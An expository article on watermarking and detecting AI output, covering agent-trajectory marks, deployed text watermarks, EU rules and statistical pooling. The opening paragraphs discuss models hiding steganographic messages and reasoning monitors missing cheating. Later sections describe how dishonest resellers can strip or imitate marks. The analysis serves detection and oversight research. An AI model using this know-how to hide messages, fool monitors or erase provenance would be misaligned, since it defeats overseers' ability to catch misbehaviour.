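A clean result provides no evidence against a hidden message if the hiding method leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because the detector's power then equals its false-positive rate. A clean result is also uninformative for the small messages in Dimgba and Williams's experiment. For the larger ones, it would roughly halve the probability that a message is present. These figures come from detectors trained on examples of the same hiding methods. An overseer who doesn't know the method doesn't know the detector's power, and so can't calculate how much a clean result should lower that probability. A steganographic gap of zero is informative only about the tasks and the sentinel in the test.

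A clean result from a reasoning monitor is stronger evidence against cheating when the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. Suppose a model reveals its plan in 80% of the runs in which it cheats on a hard task, and the monitor never misses such a statement. A clean result then lowers the probability of cheating from 10% to 2.2%. On an easier task, where the model reveals its plan only 5% of the time, the probability falls only to 9.6%. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, acknowledge that reasoning monitors miss some misbehaviour and recommend using them alongside other safety methods. These misses matter most when the actions look harmless. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something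 is wrong.

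## Experiments: marking and recognising agents' actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it search, click, run commands or send messages. Its trajectory is the log of its actions and what it observed after each one. Even a long trajectory may contain little evidence of which agent produced it, because the task determines most of the actions.

### Why token watermarks disappear from action logs

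An agent may write hundreds of tokens before it acts, but the software around it often keeps only the command. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that describes bookmarking a travel post under a certain tag. The platform records only the bookmark and the tag, so the words that could have carried a watermark are lost. A token watermark also has little effect on the agent's decision, because it mostly changes how the model words that decision.

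Outsiders rarely see an agent's tokens. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which showed only the agent's actions. Longer text that an agent produces, such as a report or a program, can still carry an ordinary watermark.

The log still shows which actions the agent chose. To find out what a function does, a coding agent might open the file or search for the function's name. If both would work, the step can be marked by using a secret key to choose between them. If only one action makes sense, marking the step would require a worse action.

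### The evidence in a 20-step task

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 20 steps. Only one action is sensible at 14 of them, but at the other six the agent has two equally good options, such as running one test or the whole test file. It can therefore complete the task in 2⁶, or 64, equally likely ways.

If a watermark preserves the agent's probabilities, the evidence equals the entropy, here 6 × 0.69 = 4.2 nats. This is slightly less than the 4.6 nats needed for a 1% false-positive rate, so at that rate no test for such a watermark can detect more than 64% of these trajectories. If two of the six steps offered four good options instead of two, the entropy would rise to 5.5 nats and an ideal test could detect every marked trajectory. A false-positive rate of one in a million would require four tasks with six two-way choices each.

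The Gumbel-max score averages 1.5 for a marked choice between two equal options and 1 for an unmarked one. The table shows how well a test based on this difference detects marked choices at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Test | Power on one task | Tasks needed for about 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal test | 64% | 2 |
| Sum of scores over the six free steps | 8% | 10 |
| Sum of scores over all 20 steps | 4% | 30 |

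The last row applies when the tester can't tell which steps were free. As with code, the forced steps add only noise.

### Agent Guide: favouring some actions

Agent Guide, first released in April 2025, works like a green list for actions. Before each action, the agent states how likely it is to choose each option. The software uses the key and the current round number to select a group of options, then raises their probabilities.

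Huang, Yang and colleagues tested it on simulated social media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. Over 50 rounds, marked agents had z-scores between 3.96 and 4.81, which means they chose from the favoured half of the options 39 to 42 times. Unmarked agents never scored above 1.41, and the threshold was 2. But there were only 12 unmarked runs, so the absence of false positives is compatible with a true false-positive rate as high as 22%.

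The mark must also have been strong, because the software has to multiply the odds of favoured actions by four to raise their share from 50% to about 80%. The experiment didn't measure whether this made the agents worse at any task. When An and colleagues tried Agent Guide with three small open models on three other benchmarks, the z-scores ranged from −2.17 to 1.83, all below the threshold.

### AgentMark: an identifier without a bias

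*AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, January 2026) avoids the bias. It also asks the agent for a list of probabilities, but hides the bits of an identifier in the choice without changing those probabilities. Suppose the agent gives one tool a probability of 70% and another 30%. In 40% of cases, the software picks the first tool and hides nothing. In the other 60%, it treats the two tools as equally likely and uses one bit of the identifier to choose between them. The software still picks the first tool 70% of the time (40% + 30%), and the step carries 0.6 bits on average, compared with an entropy of 0.88 bits.

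The researchers ran DeepSeek-Chat on two benchmarks that most later studies also use. In ToolBench, agents answer requests by calling real web services, and in ALFWorld they do household chores in a text-based simulation. ALFWorld has one set of familiar environments and one of new ones. The next table compares AgentMark with a red-green mark that makes half of the actions more likely.

| Benchmark | Success, unmarked | Success, red-green | Success, AgentMark | Hidden bits per task |
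|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, familiar | 89.5% | 78.8% | 89.3% | 25.5 |
| ALFWorld, new | 96.8% | 94.5% | 97.5% | 28.4 |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 58.5% | 59.7% | 4.9 |

A tester who knows the identifier gains 0.69 nats of evidence from each bit. An average ToolBench task therefore provides 3.4 nats, which is too little for a 1% false-positive rate. An ALFWorld task provides about 18 nats, which is enough for a false-positive rate of one in a million.

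A tester who doesn't know the identifier must first recover it, so only the surplus bits, those beyond the identifier's length, count as evidence. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, eight surplus bits reduced the false-positive rate to 0.4%. At the average rates in the table, collecting all 136 bits would take about 28 ToolBench tasks or six familiar ALFWorld tasks, all from the same agent. An eight-bit identifier with the same surplus would take about four ToolBench tasks.

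### Sequential marking: choices that depend on recent actions

An and colleagues' scheme, released in May 2026, uses the agent's last three actions instead of the round number to determine which actions to favour. Each of eight keyed draws selects a few actions, and actions selected by more draws get a larger boost. As in Wang and Shang's experiments on short texts, the p-value comes from comparing the real key with random keys, in this case 1,000 of them. This controls false positives even if the agent's actions depend on each other.

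The experiments tested three small open models on ToolBench, ALFWorld and a simulated social network called OASIS. The real key scored higher than every random key in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had a p-value of 0.010. The paper's predicted score shifts imply that each test pooled at least 386 actions on ToolBench, 697 on ALFWorld and 88 on OASIS. A single ToolBench task had at most six steps, and the first three couldn't carry a mark if the history restarted with each task.

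The mark may make agents worse at their tasks. Before applying the boost, the software treats every action as having a probability of at least 20%. If an agent has ten options and is 91% sure of one, with 1% on each of the others, this step alone cuts the preferred action's probability to 34%. An and colleagues state that the agents remained as useful, but give no task success rates.

### TRACE: one trajectory and many

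Gao, Li and colleagues (July 2026) combine two marks in *TRACE*. The first is a Gumbel-max watermark on the choice of action, using random numbers determined by a key and the previous action. They prove that each choice raises the average score by at least half the entropy of that choice.

The second mark, a "tally", changes the format of the log rather than the agent's behaviour, so the entropy limit doesn't apply to it. The software adds a redundant record to the log after about half of the decisions, which a second key selects. An unmarked log matches this pattern at each decision with a probability of one half, so every decision, even a forced one, provides 0.69 nats of evidence. Seven decisions are enough for a false-positive rate below 1%. The tally added 11 to 12 records to an average ALFWorld log.

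The experiments used GPT-5.4-mini and measured power for one trajectory and for groups of 10 or 50. All figures are at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Benchmark and mark | 1 trajectory | 10 trajectories | 50 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, TRACE choice of action | 8.0% | 61.8% | 100% |
| ToolBench, TRACE tally | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| ToolBench, red-green | 3.0% | 56.3% | 100% |
| ToolBench, AgentMark | 13.0% | 100% | 100% |
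| ALFWorld (familiar), TRACE choice of action | 87.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ALFWorld (familiar), TRACE tally | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ALFWorld (familiar), red-green | 56.2% | 100% | 100% |

The number of decisions explains most of the difference between the benchmarks. A ToolBench task had about 1.4 decisions that could carry a mark, while an ALFWorld task had 23 to 25 steps. A stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, lowered the action mark's detection rate for single trajectories further, to 64.8% for ALFWorld in familiar environments and 5.1% for ToolBench.

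TRACE had no clear effect on task success. Agents completed 83.6% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks with TRACE and 82.4% without a mark. On ToolBench, they completed 76.6% with TRACE and 77.2% without a mark. The red-green mark lowered success on the familiar ALFWorld tasks to 74.3%, much as a green list can break code.

### TrajMark: how coding agents read files

*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) marks the actions of coding agents. These agents often inspect files, and can usually do so with either of two similar commands. A key selects about 30% of file names. The first time the agent reads a selected file in a task, the software uses whichever command encodes part of a six-bit identifier. This overrides the agent's preference, so the mark works even if the agent would always have used the same command.

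The tester needs usable reads of at least ten differently named files. With ten, an unmarked log has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a given identifier on every read. A single task rarely provides that many. The reported z-scores imply roughly 26 to 106 usable reads per batch of 50 trajectories, or about 0.5 to 2 per task.

Zeng and colleagues tested three agent programs with three models on three lists of 50 tasks each. They treated each combination as a batch and recovered the correct identifier from all 27. Marked agents solved 26.9% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 26.3% for unmarked ones.

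Seemingly equivalent commands can affect the agent differently because they may return different amounts of text. A denser mark, adapted from AgentMark, could change the command for every eligible read, and it reduced the success rate to 18.4%. For one agent program with GPT-5 mini, the rate fell from 28.0% to 4.7%.

### Missing, edited and imitated entries

A missing entry can also weaken the evidence from later actions. In Agent Guide, the favoured actions depend on the round number, so if one early action is missing, the tester compares every later action with the wrong group. In the scheme of An and colleagues, a missing action affects only its own scored transition and up to three following ones that depend on it. AgentMark spreads the identifier over many steps, so the tester can recover it from any sufficiently large set of surviving bits.

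AgentMark's tester needs the original observations to recreate the random numbers. When Huang, Tan and colleagues reworded the observations without changing their meaning, only about 17% of the marked steps still gave the right bits.

Gao and colleagues studied a dishonest reseller who sells access to another company's agent under its own name and controls the logs. The reseller might delete observations, or have a language model replace the recorded actions with other plausible ones. The table shows the power of each mark on ToolBench at a nominal 1% false-positive rate. Each test pooled 118 to 127 trajectories.

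| Change to the logs | TRACE choice of action | TRACE tally | Red-green | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% of observations deleted | 100% | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% of observations deleted | 93% | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| 40% of actions replaced | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% of actions replaced | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% deleted and 80% replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

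Pooling more logs doesn't make the action mark easier to detect after heavy replacement. Each replacement is an option that the keyed draw rejected, so it tends to score lower than an action in an unmarked log, and adding logs makes the total more negative. Replacement doesn't affect the tally, because the tally depends only on the number and position of the records.

TrajMark tolerates random damage well. The tester recovered the identifier from at least 96.3% of batches after random changes to 20% of the actions, and from at least 76.5% after changes to 50%. Someone who knew which reads carried the mark could do more harm. When half of those reads were deleted, the tester recovered the right identifier from only one of 27 batches.

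TrajMark can also reveal edits to a single trajectory. It inserts extra read-only actions as seals, and the type of each seal depends on the key and the preceding actions. There are 12 types, so an edited passage has about a one in 12 chance of matching its seal. Further seals cover pairs of passages and the end of the log. Together, the seals detected 95.5% to 100% of single edits across the test conditions, and usually narrowed the edit's location to about 15 actions. In one agent program, they added about seven actions per trajectory, or 22%.

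These marks also risk false attribution. Several of them produce the same preference whenever a situation recurs, such as the same three preceding actions or the same file name. Someone who collects enough marked logs could learn to imitate these preferences, and a model trained on the logs might pick them up by accident. An and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on watermarked text inherited the watermark. Two other schemes, AgentWM and ActHook, are designed to use such inheritance to detect agents trained on stolen logs. The false-positive rates are calculated on the assumption that whoever produced the log had no knowledge of the key, so they don't cover imitation.

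### Signed logs need no minimum length

If a trusted party keeps the log, cryptography can identify the log's source without statistical evidence from the actions. The logger computes a short fingerprint of each entry together with the previous fingerprint, then signs the result with a secret key. Changing an earlier entry changes every later fingerprint, so the signatures no longer match.

An authentication code works even for a log with a single, completely predictable entry. A forger has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing a 128-bit code. To reach the same false-positive rate, an ideal test of a behavioural mark would need 128 choices between two equally likely options, or 22 tasks like the 20-step example. Zeng and colleagues prefer signed or chained logs whenever a trusted logger can create them and later users preserve and check the signatures.

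A behavioural mark is useful when those conditions fail, because the actions may then be the only evidence available. The dishonest reseller can remove the original company's signature, and an unsigned log doesn't show who produced it. A social media platform sees an account's likes and posts but has no access to the operator's log. Someone who publishes a collection of trajectories may keep the actions and discard the signatures.

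The tester still needs some reliable information. TRACE requires the list of actions that were available at each step, and its defence against edited logs includes comparing them with the provider's own execution records. Gao and colleagues assume this comparison is possible but didn't test it. If the provider's records are complete and trustworthy, they may be enough to identify the agent's actions without a watermark.

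A missing mark is also hard to interpret. All five schemes rely on software around the model, so a copy run without this software leaves no mark. A reseller who switches to a different model also produces unmarked logs. Gao and colleagues note that the missing mark can expose the reseller's false claim about which model it uses, but can't identify the substitute.

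## Deployed systems: minimum lengths, product limits and European rules

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all watermark at least some of the text their models produce. They publicly document which products carry a watermark, but outsiders can rarely test for it. European law now requires providers to make AI-generated text detectable, although the accompanying code of practice exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking.

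### Claude's watermark

Claude's text watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, as Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to one region. The watermark covers Claude's apps, its programming tool Claude Code and access through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, including some released before August 2026. Six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the default sampling settings. These are the temperature, "top-k", which limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and "top-p", which limits it to the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Anthropic doesn't explain why. All three settings can reduce the model's choices, and a top-k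 of 1 leaves only one possible token. But this effect isn't specific to older models, so the six may also have a separate technical limitation.

Anthropic acknowledges that detection works poorly on short samples and that factual passages and code carry less of the watermark than some other kinds of text. In code, arbitrary choices of terms and the wording of comments can still carry the watermark.

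Proofreading leaves even less to detect. Suppose Claude corrects a 500-word essay, or about 670 tokens, and has two equally good options at 20 of them. An ideal test could reach a false-positive rate of one in a million. A simple sum of scores, like that of Christ and colleagues, would have an expected z-score of only about 0.5 because the other 650 tokens add noise. Real grammar corrections usually offer less choice than this.

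Translation has the opposite effect, because Claude chooses every word. A student who writes an essay in Polish and asks Claude to translate it hands in fully watermarked text, even though the ideas are the student's own. A positive result therefore shows Claude probably processed the text, but not who composed it. Someone may also have changed the text afterwards.

Only approved organisations can test for the mark. Anthropic offers its detector in a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. Selected companies that must check their own Claude output can also apply. A university might gain access, but a student who wants to challenge its result has no public tool to repeat the test. Anthropic's free public checker reads only the signed metadata in files, which is lost when someone copies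 the text.

### Google, OpenAI and other providers

Google put its text watermark into the Gemini app and website in 2024, but developers who use Gemini through its programming interface (API) had trouble finding out whether their text was marked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person replied that it was not, then checked with the team and corrected the answer to say that API text does carry the watermark. Another reply said that Google doesn't publish when it began marking each model's text. Even with a working detector, a tester might not know whether a text came from before or after marking began.

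Google's public detector doesn't accept text. In 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* introduced an early version for selected testers and described uploading "an image, audio track, video or piece of text". In October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a version for everyone. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) lists the 20 file formats this version accepts: 11 for images, three for video and six for audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* also mentions only image, video and audio files.

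According to the forum thread, Google offers no public or self-service way to test text from its hosted models. Its open-source text detector works only for people who run their own model with their own keys. Google is developing text support for a separate detection service but has given no release date.

OpenAI announced its text watermark in October 2026. The system, called textGrain, applies to eligible users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can choose to turn it on (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*). It covers code as well as prose (Bonk, 2026, *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*). OpenAI's own tests showed that editing can weaken the mark, according to *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026). OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking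 as an early technology with significant limitations, and the company is giving researchers access to the detector first.

| Company | Text that carries a watermark | Who can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations, in a private preview |
| Google | Gemini app, website and API | No public or self-service tool |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; API output if the customer opts in | Researchers first |

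Other providers may mark only some kinds of output. InfoQ (2026) describes Meta's measures as signed metadata and image watermarks, and doesn't mention a text watermark. It also reports that open-source tools for removing marks appeared within hours of the rollout. A moderator checking an anonymous post would therefore need access to several private detectors, and would still learn little if none of them found a mark.

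### Minimum lengths for commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors that don't use a key often refuse to analyse texts below a minimum length. The table converts their minimums to tokens using the ratio in ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* of 200 tokens to about 150 words.

| Detector | Minimum length | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 50 words | 67 |
| Originality.ai (website) | 100 words | 133 |
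| Turnitin (since 2023) | 300 words | 400 |

In 2023, Turnitin raised the minimum length for its AI detector from 150 to 300 words. It said that accuracy improved with more text and that it wanted to focus on long-form writing.

A minimum length is the shortest text a company is willing to assess. It doesn't measure how often the results are wrong, so the order of the table isn't a ranking of the products. Pangram has the lowest minimum and made very few errors on short passages in Jabarian and Imas's test. But another product's higher minimum could reflect either a weaker method or a stricter standard.

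All three companies also measure length in words, although the evidence in a text depends on how predictable those words are. A 300-word form letter that meets Turnitin's minimum can contain fewer free word choices than a 60-word poem.

### What European law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated. The technical methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply.

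The Act makes an exception for AI that only assists with a task. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, notes that the Act doesn't define this exception and suggests that it could cover standard editing and grammar correction. These tasks are also hard to watermark, because the original text largely determines the output and leaves few word choices that could carry a watermark.

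Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose. A company that uses other methods must convince the national authorities that those methods are sufficient. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, and the Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the section on marking.

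The first draft, *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), listed short texts and code as areas that needed further work, and its drafters asked for advice on how to mark them. They noted that marking very short texts would reduce the texts' quality.

### Short texts and code in the final code of practice

The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) exempts "very short text", defined as text under 200 tokens, from watermarking. Bontcheva and colleagues judge that current methods can mark text of 200 tokens or longer with at least basic reliability, and they expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

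The rules require only a watermark for free-form text, such as a chat reply, because it has no place to attach metadata. Text in a container, such as a PDF or Word file, also needs digitally signed metadata. The exemption for very short text covers only the watermark.

| Output | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply of 100 tokens | Not possible | Not required |
| Chat reply of 500 tokens | Not possible | Required |
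| PDF with 100 tokens of text | Required | Not required |
| PDF with 500 tokens of text | Required | Required |

The final code has no separate rule for software. If a program counts as free-form text, which is only one reading of the rules, a 500-token script needs a watermark but a 57-token function doesn't. The human solutions in Lee and colleagues' Python tasks average 57 tokens. The Commission interprets Article 50 in separate guidelines, published on 20 July according to DLA Piper (2026).

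Providers are free to mark shorter output. Anthropic's watermark applies to all text from supported models, with no minimum length. A provider that marked only the output that the written threshold covers could leave a long article unmarked if a user requested it in pieces of 150 tokens.

Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally free and open to the public. But they may restrict tests for free-form text to verified experts, including regulators, journalists and researchers, because the results can be misleading or uncertain. This restriction is meant to last only until better methods become standard. It also makes the marks somewhat harder to remove, since anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the mark disappeared.

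In the Google forum thread, several developers asked how they could comply when they had no way to test Gemini's text. They read the Commission's guidelines as allowing them to rely on Google's watermark only if both marking and detection are available.

### Accuracy at 200 tokens

The code sets no numerical standard for reliability. At 200 tokens, an ideal test with a false-positive rate of one in a million needs only about 0.07 nats of entropy per token, but practical tests need much more. Bahri and Wieting's Gumbel-max results imply that about 190 tokens would give 90% power at a 1% false-positive rate on open-ended answers. The code's threshold is therefore plausible for ordinary prose if a 1% false-positive rate is acceptable, but it may be too low for predictable text or stricter tests.

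A stricter test requires a higher average g-value or a longer text. In SynthID-Text with 30 rounds and a plain average of the g-values, unmarked text averages 0.5. At 200 tokens, the threshold is 0.515 for a 1% false-positive rate and 0.531 for a rate of one in a million. A text with a steady average of 0.515 would need more than 800 tokens to pass at the stricter rate. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many rounds Claude's version uses or where it sets its threshold, so outsiders can't do the same calculation for Claude.

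Neither Anthropic's two explanations of its watermark nor Google's replies on the forum give error rates for any length. The SynthID-Text figures that Dathathri, Omidi and their colleagues report come from research experiments, not from the deployed detectors. Google has published more precise figures for images. Rijo cites a test in which one version of the image watermark was detected 99.72% of the time at a 0.1% false-positive rate, even under the most damaging alterations. An image has far more places to hold a mark than a short text, so this result doesn't indicate how well the text detector works.

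More figures may exist than have been published. The code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires signatories to measure and report accuracy on content of different lengths and subjects, using their own benchmarks until common ones are available. Signatories must give their compliance documents to the authorities on request, but the code doesn't explicitly require them to publish the results.

Using several companies' detectors together also makes short texts harder to detect reliably. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example by sending a text to each relevant detector. If ten companies each test a human text at a 1% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one flags it is 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each detector needs a rate of about 0.1%, which requires another 2.3 nats of evidence.

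The code also allows a "signpost", a publicly readable mark that indicates which detector to use. This would avoid the extra tests, but in free-form text the signpost must also be encoded in the model's word choices. Identifying one of 16 companies takes four bits, or four choices between two equally likely words, before allowing for errors and edits.

### Looking text up in a provider's log

A provider can also identify text by storing each output its models write and indexing the word sequences in it. When someone submits a text, the software searches the index for its word sequences. This works without a watermark, so the model can write as it normally would.

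The difficulty with short texts is coincidence. "Thank you for your message" will appear in any large log, whoever wrote the copy that someone submits. If a log contains N tokens, and p is the probability that the model writes a particular string starting at any one of them, the expected number of accidental matches is N × p. To keep this number below α, the string's total surprise, −ln p, must be at least

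ln N + ln(1/α).

For a log of one trillion tokens and α = 1%, this is 27.6 + 4.6, or about 32 nats. The table gives the shortest string that meets the requirement.

| Average surprise per token | Log of one billion tokens | Log of one trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | 13 tokens | 17 tokens |
| 1 nat | 26 tokens | 33 tokens |
| 0.1 nats | 254 tokens | 323 tokens |
| 0.01 nats | 2,533 tokens | 3,224 tokens |

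A log that is 1,000 times larger adds only 6.9 nats to the requirement, so predictability matters much more than log size. The calculation treats every place in the log alike, although many users ask similar questions. If thousands of students ask about the same novel, the answers they get will share more phrases than assumed in the table. A common one-line code fix could appear in the log many times without showing who wrote a particular copy.

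Lookup can identify distinctive short texts that a watermark test usually misses. A 30-token reply with 2 nats of surprise per token has 60 nats, almost twice what a search of a trillion-token log requires. But if someone changes one word in the middle, an exact search finds only two pieces of about 15 tokens, each with about 29 nats, slightly less than the requirement.

The software can tolerate edits by accepting near matches, but this makes coincidences more likely. If it allows any one of the 30 tokens to be replaced with any of 99 alternatives, almost 3,000 different strings count as a match. This raises the requirement by at most 8 nats, and the 30-token reply can still meet it. Allowing more edits raises the requirement further.

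Even an exact match doesn't prove that the model composed the text. If a student asks a model to proofread an essay and it changes only two commas, the log will record nearly the whole essay as the model's output. The European code allows providers that log text to record only the output, and creates no general duty to keep prompts. An output log alone would not show that the student had supplied the essay.

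Logging became less important as the drafters revised the code. Mondaq describes an earlier version that let providers use logging where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, with text as the example. According to Freshfields, the first draft required logging or similar methods "where necessary". The final code makes these methods optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone. The code therefore requires neither a watermark nor a log for a chat reply under 200 tokens.

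Providers that choose to log outputs must let users control what is stored and for how long, and must delete entries that are no longer needed. A search may therefore fail because the provider deleted the output or never recorded it. The signed logs of agents' actions discussed earlier serve a different purpose. They prove where a preserved record came from, but don't identify a text that has lost its record.

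Lookup is more practical in a closed system. Puccetti expects schools to make more use of self-contained AI systems whose logs tutors can check. If 30 students each generate 100,000 tokens, the log contains three million. To keep the rate of accidental matches to 1%, a search then needs about 19.5 nats, or 20 tokens at 1 nat each. If the school also keeps the prompts, the tutor can see whether a student asked for an essay or submitted one for correction. The log won't help if the student used a different system.

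## Combining many short outputs

A post that is too short to judge alone can still add to the evidence about the account that published it. Suppose machine-written posts have an average z-score of 0.8. At a 1% false-positive rate, which requires a threshold of 2.33, a test on one post catches only 6% of them. Adding the z-scores of 25 independent posts from one account and dividing by √25 keeps the standard deviation for human accounts at 1 but raises the average for machine-run accounts to 25 × 0.8 / 5 = 4.0. The test then catches 95% of machine-run accounts at the same false-positive rate. Pooling agents' trajectories raises the detection rate in the same way.

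Pooling works only if the tester knows, from evidence other than the scores, that the outputs share a source or belong to one collection. A tester who picked the 25 highest-scoring posts out of 1,000 unrelated human-written posts would get a pooled z-score of about 11.7. Even when pooling is valid, the result applies to the group and can't show which outputs a machine wrote.

### Why watermarks pool better than writing style

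The gain from pooling depends on the posts being independent, and posts by one person rarely are. A style-based detector will score someone who writes short, plain sentences as slightly machine-like in every post. Suppose scores of posts from the same account have a correlation of 0.1, meaning that a tenth of the variation comes from lasting differences between accounts. The pooled score of n posts then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.1(n − 1)), instead of the 1 it would have if the posts were independent.

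| Posts pooled | Power, independent posts | Power, correlation of 0.1 | False positives if the tester ignores the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 1% |
| 25 | 95% | 44% | 10% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 54% | 24% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 58% | 41% |

The power figures are for a 1% false-positive rate, with a threshold that accounts for the correlation. Power never exceeds about 58%, however many posts are combined, because averaging reduces the variation between an account's posts but not the differences between accounts' long-run averages. Among human accounts, these long-run averages have a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.32, and the calculation assumes the same spread among machine-run accounts. Chakraborty and colleagues reported a more hopeful result for many samples, but they assumed that the samples were independent.

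A watermark largely avoids this problem. Its random numbers come from a secret key unrelated to the writer's habits, so the scores of unmarked posts stay independent even when the style is distinctive, and the tester can calculate the false-positive rate for the whole pool. The scores of marked posts can still vary between accounts, because some accounts write about more predictable subjects, but this affects only the test's power. If the posts were marked with different keys, the tester has to run a separate test for each key.

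Repetition is the main exception, because many watermarks give a repeated phrase the same random numbers each time. Suppose a person ends each of 25 posts with the same eight-token farewell and writes 40 other tokens per post. If half of the vocabulary is green, at least six of the farewell tokens will be green about one time in seven. With six green farewell tokens, and half of the other 1,000 tokens green, the pooled z-score is 2.9 and the test wrongly flags the account. Counting the farewell only once lowers the z-score to 0.1. The tester must count each repeated sequence only once across the whole account, not just within each post, including standard greetings, quotations and reposts.

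### Accounts that use AI only sometimes

Many people write some posts themselves and use a model for others. If a model wrote a fifth of an account's posts, the average z-score per post falls from 0.8 to 0.16. The tester needs (4.0 / 0.16)², or 625, independent posts to bring the average pooled z-score back to 4.0. As with a text that is only partly machine-written, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the machine-written share. With a style-based detector and a correlation of 0.1 between posts' scores, the ceiling on power would fall from 58% to about 3%.

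Even after correctly flagging an account, the tester can't say much about whether any one post is machine-written. If a fifth of the account's posts are machine-written, a post with a z-score of 2 has only a 47% chance of being one of them.

Adding up the scores is a poor test when machine-written posts are rare but individually easy to detect. Suppose an account has 1,000 posts, ten of which are machine-written with an average z-score of 3. At a 1% false-positive rate, the sum test catches only about 8% of such accounts, because the other 990 posts add too much noise. The tester could instead count the posts with a z-score above 3. A fully human account would have 1.3 of these on average, and the ten machine-written posts add about five more. Flagging every account with at least six such posts catches about 66% of the accounts with ten machine-written posts, with a false-positive rate of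 only 0.3%.

The tester usually doesn't know in advance which cut-off to use. Higher criticism, a test that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin developed from an idea of John Tukey's, tries all of them. It converts each post's score to a p-value and computes

HC = max over p of √n (F(p) − p) / √(p(1 − p)),

where F(p) is the share of posts with a p-value of p or less. In human accounts F(p) should be close to p, so a large HC means that too many posts have extreme scores.

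Higher criticism doesn't help when each machine-written post is only slightly unusual. In the example with 625 posts, about 13 posts would exceed the 1% threshold, compared with about 6 in a human account. This excess is about 2.7 standard deviations, while the sum test reaches 4.0. Higher criticism also needs accurate p-values for extreme scores, and a style-based detector needs a very large sample of human posts to estimate them.

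### Evidence that a tester can check at any time

A test planned for 25 posts is awkward for a platform that sees new posts every day. Chen and Wang (2024) point out in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* that if the platform instead tests each post as it arrives and flags the account after the first positive result, the false-positive rate approaches 100% as posts accumulate. If a detector clears 99% of human posts and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 22% of human accounts within 25 posts and 95% within 300.

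An e-process solves this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and, before each token, bets that the token's keyed random number U will be high, as it tends to be under the Gumbel-max watermark. The stake grows if U is high and shrinks if U is low. In unmarked text, U is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the tester sets the payouts so that each bet multiplies the stake by a factor that averages 1. The tester therefore can't expect to gain unless there is a watermark.

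Luo, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online LLM Watermark Detection via Rao-Blackwellized E-Processes*, use an especially simple payout:

factor = (1 − λ) / (1 − U)^λ.

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the tester bets. With λ = 1/2, six tokens might give the following results.

| Token's random number U | Factor | Stake after the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
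| 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.02 |
| 0.99 | 5.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 5.10 |
| 0.98 | 3.54 | 18.0 |
| 0.90 | 1.58 | 28.5 |

The tester flags the text once the stake reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate. This threshold is 20 for a rate of 5% and 100 for 1%. In this example, the stake reaches 20 at the sixth token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of evidence in nats, and the threshold becomes ln(1/α), as in the ideal test. The tester can also carry the product over from one post to the next, treating an account as one long text.

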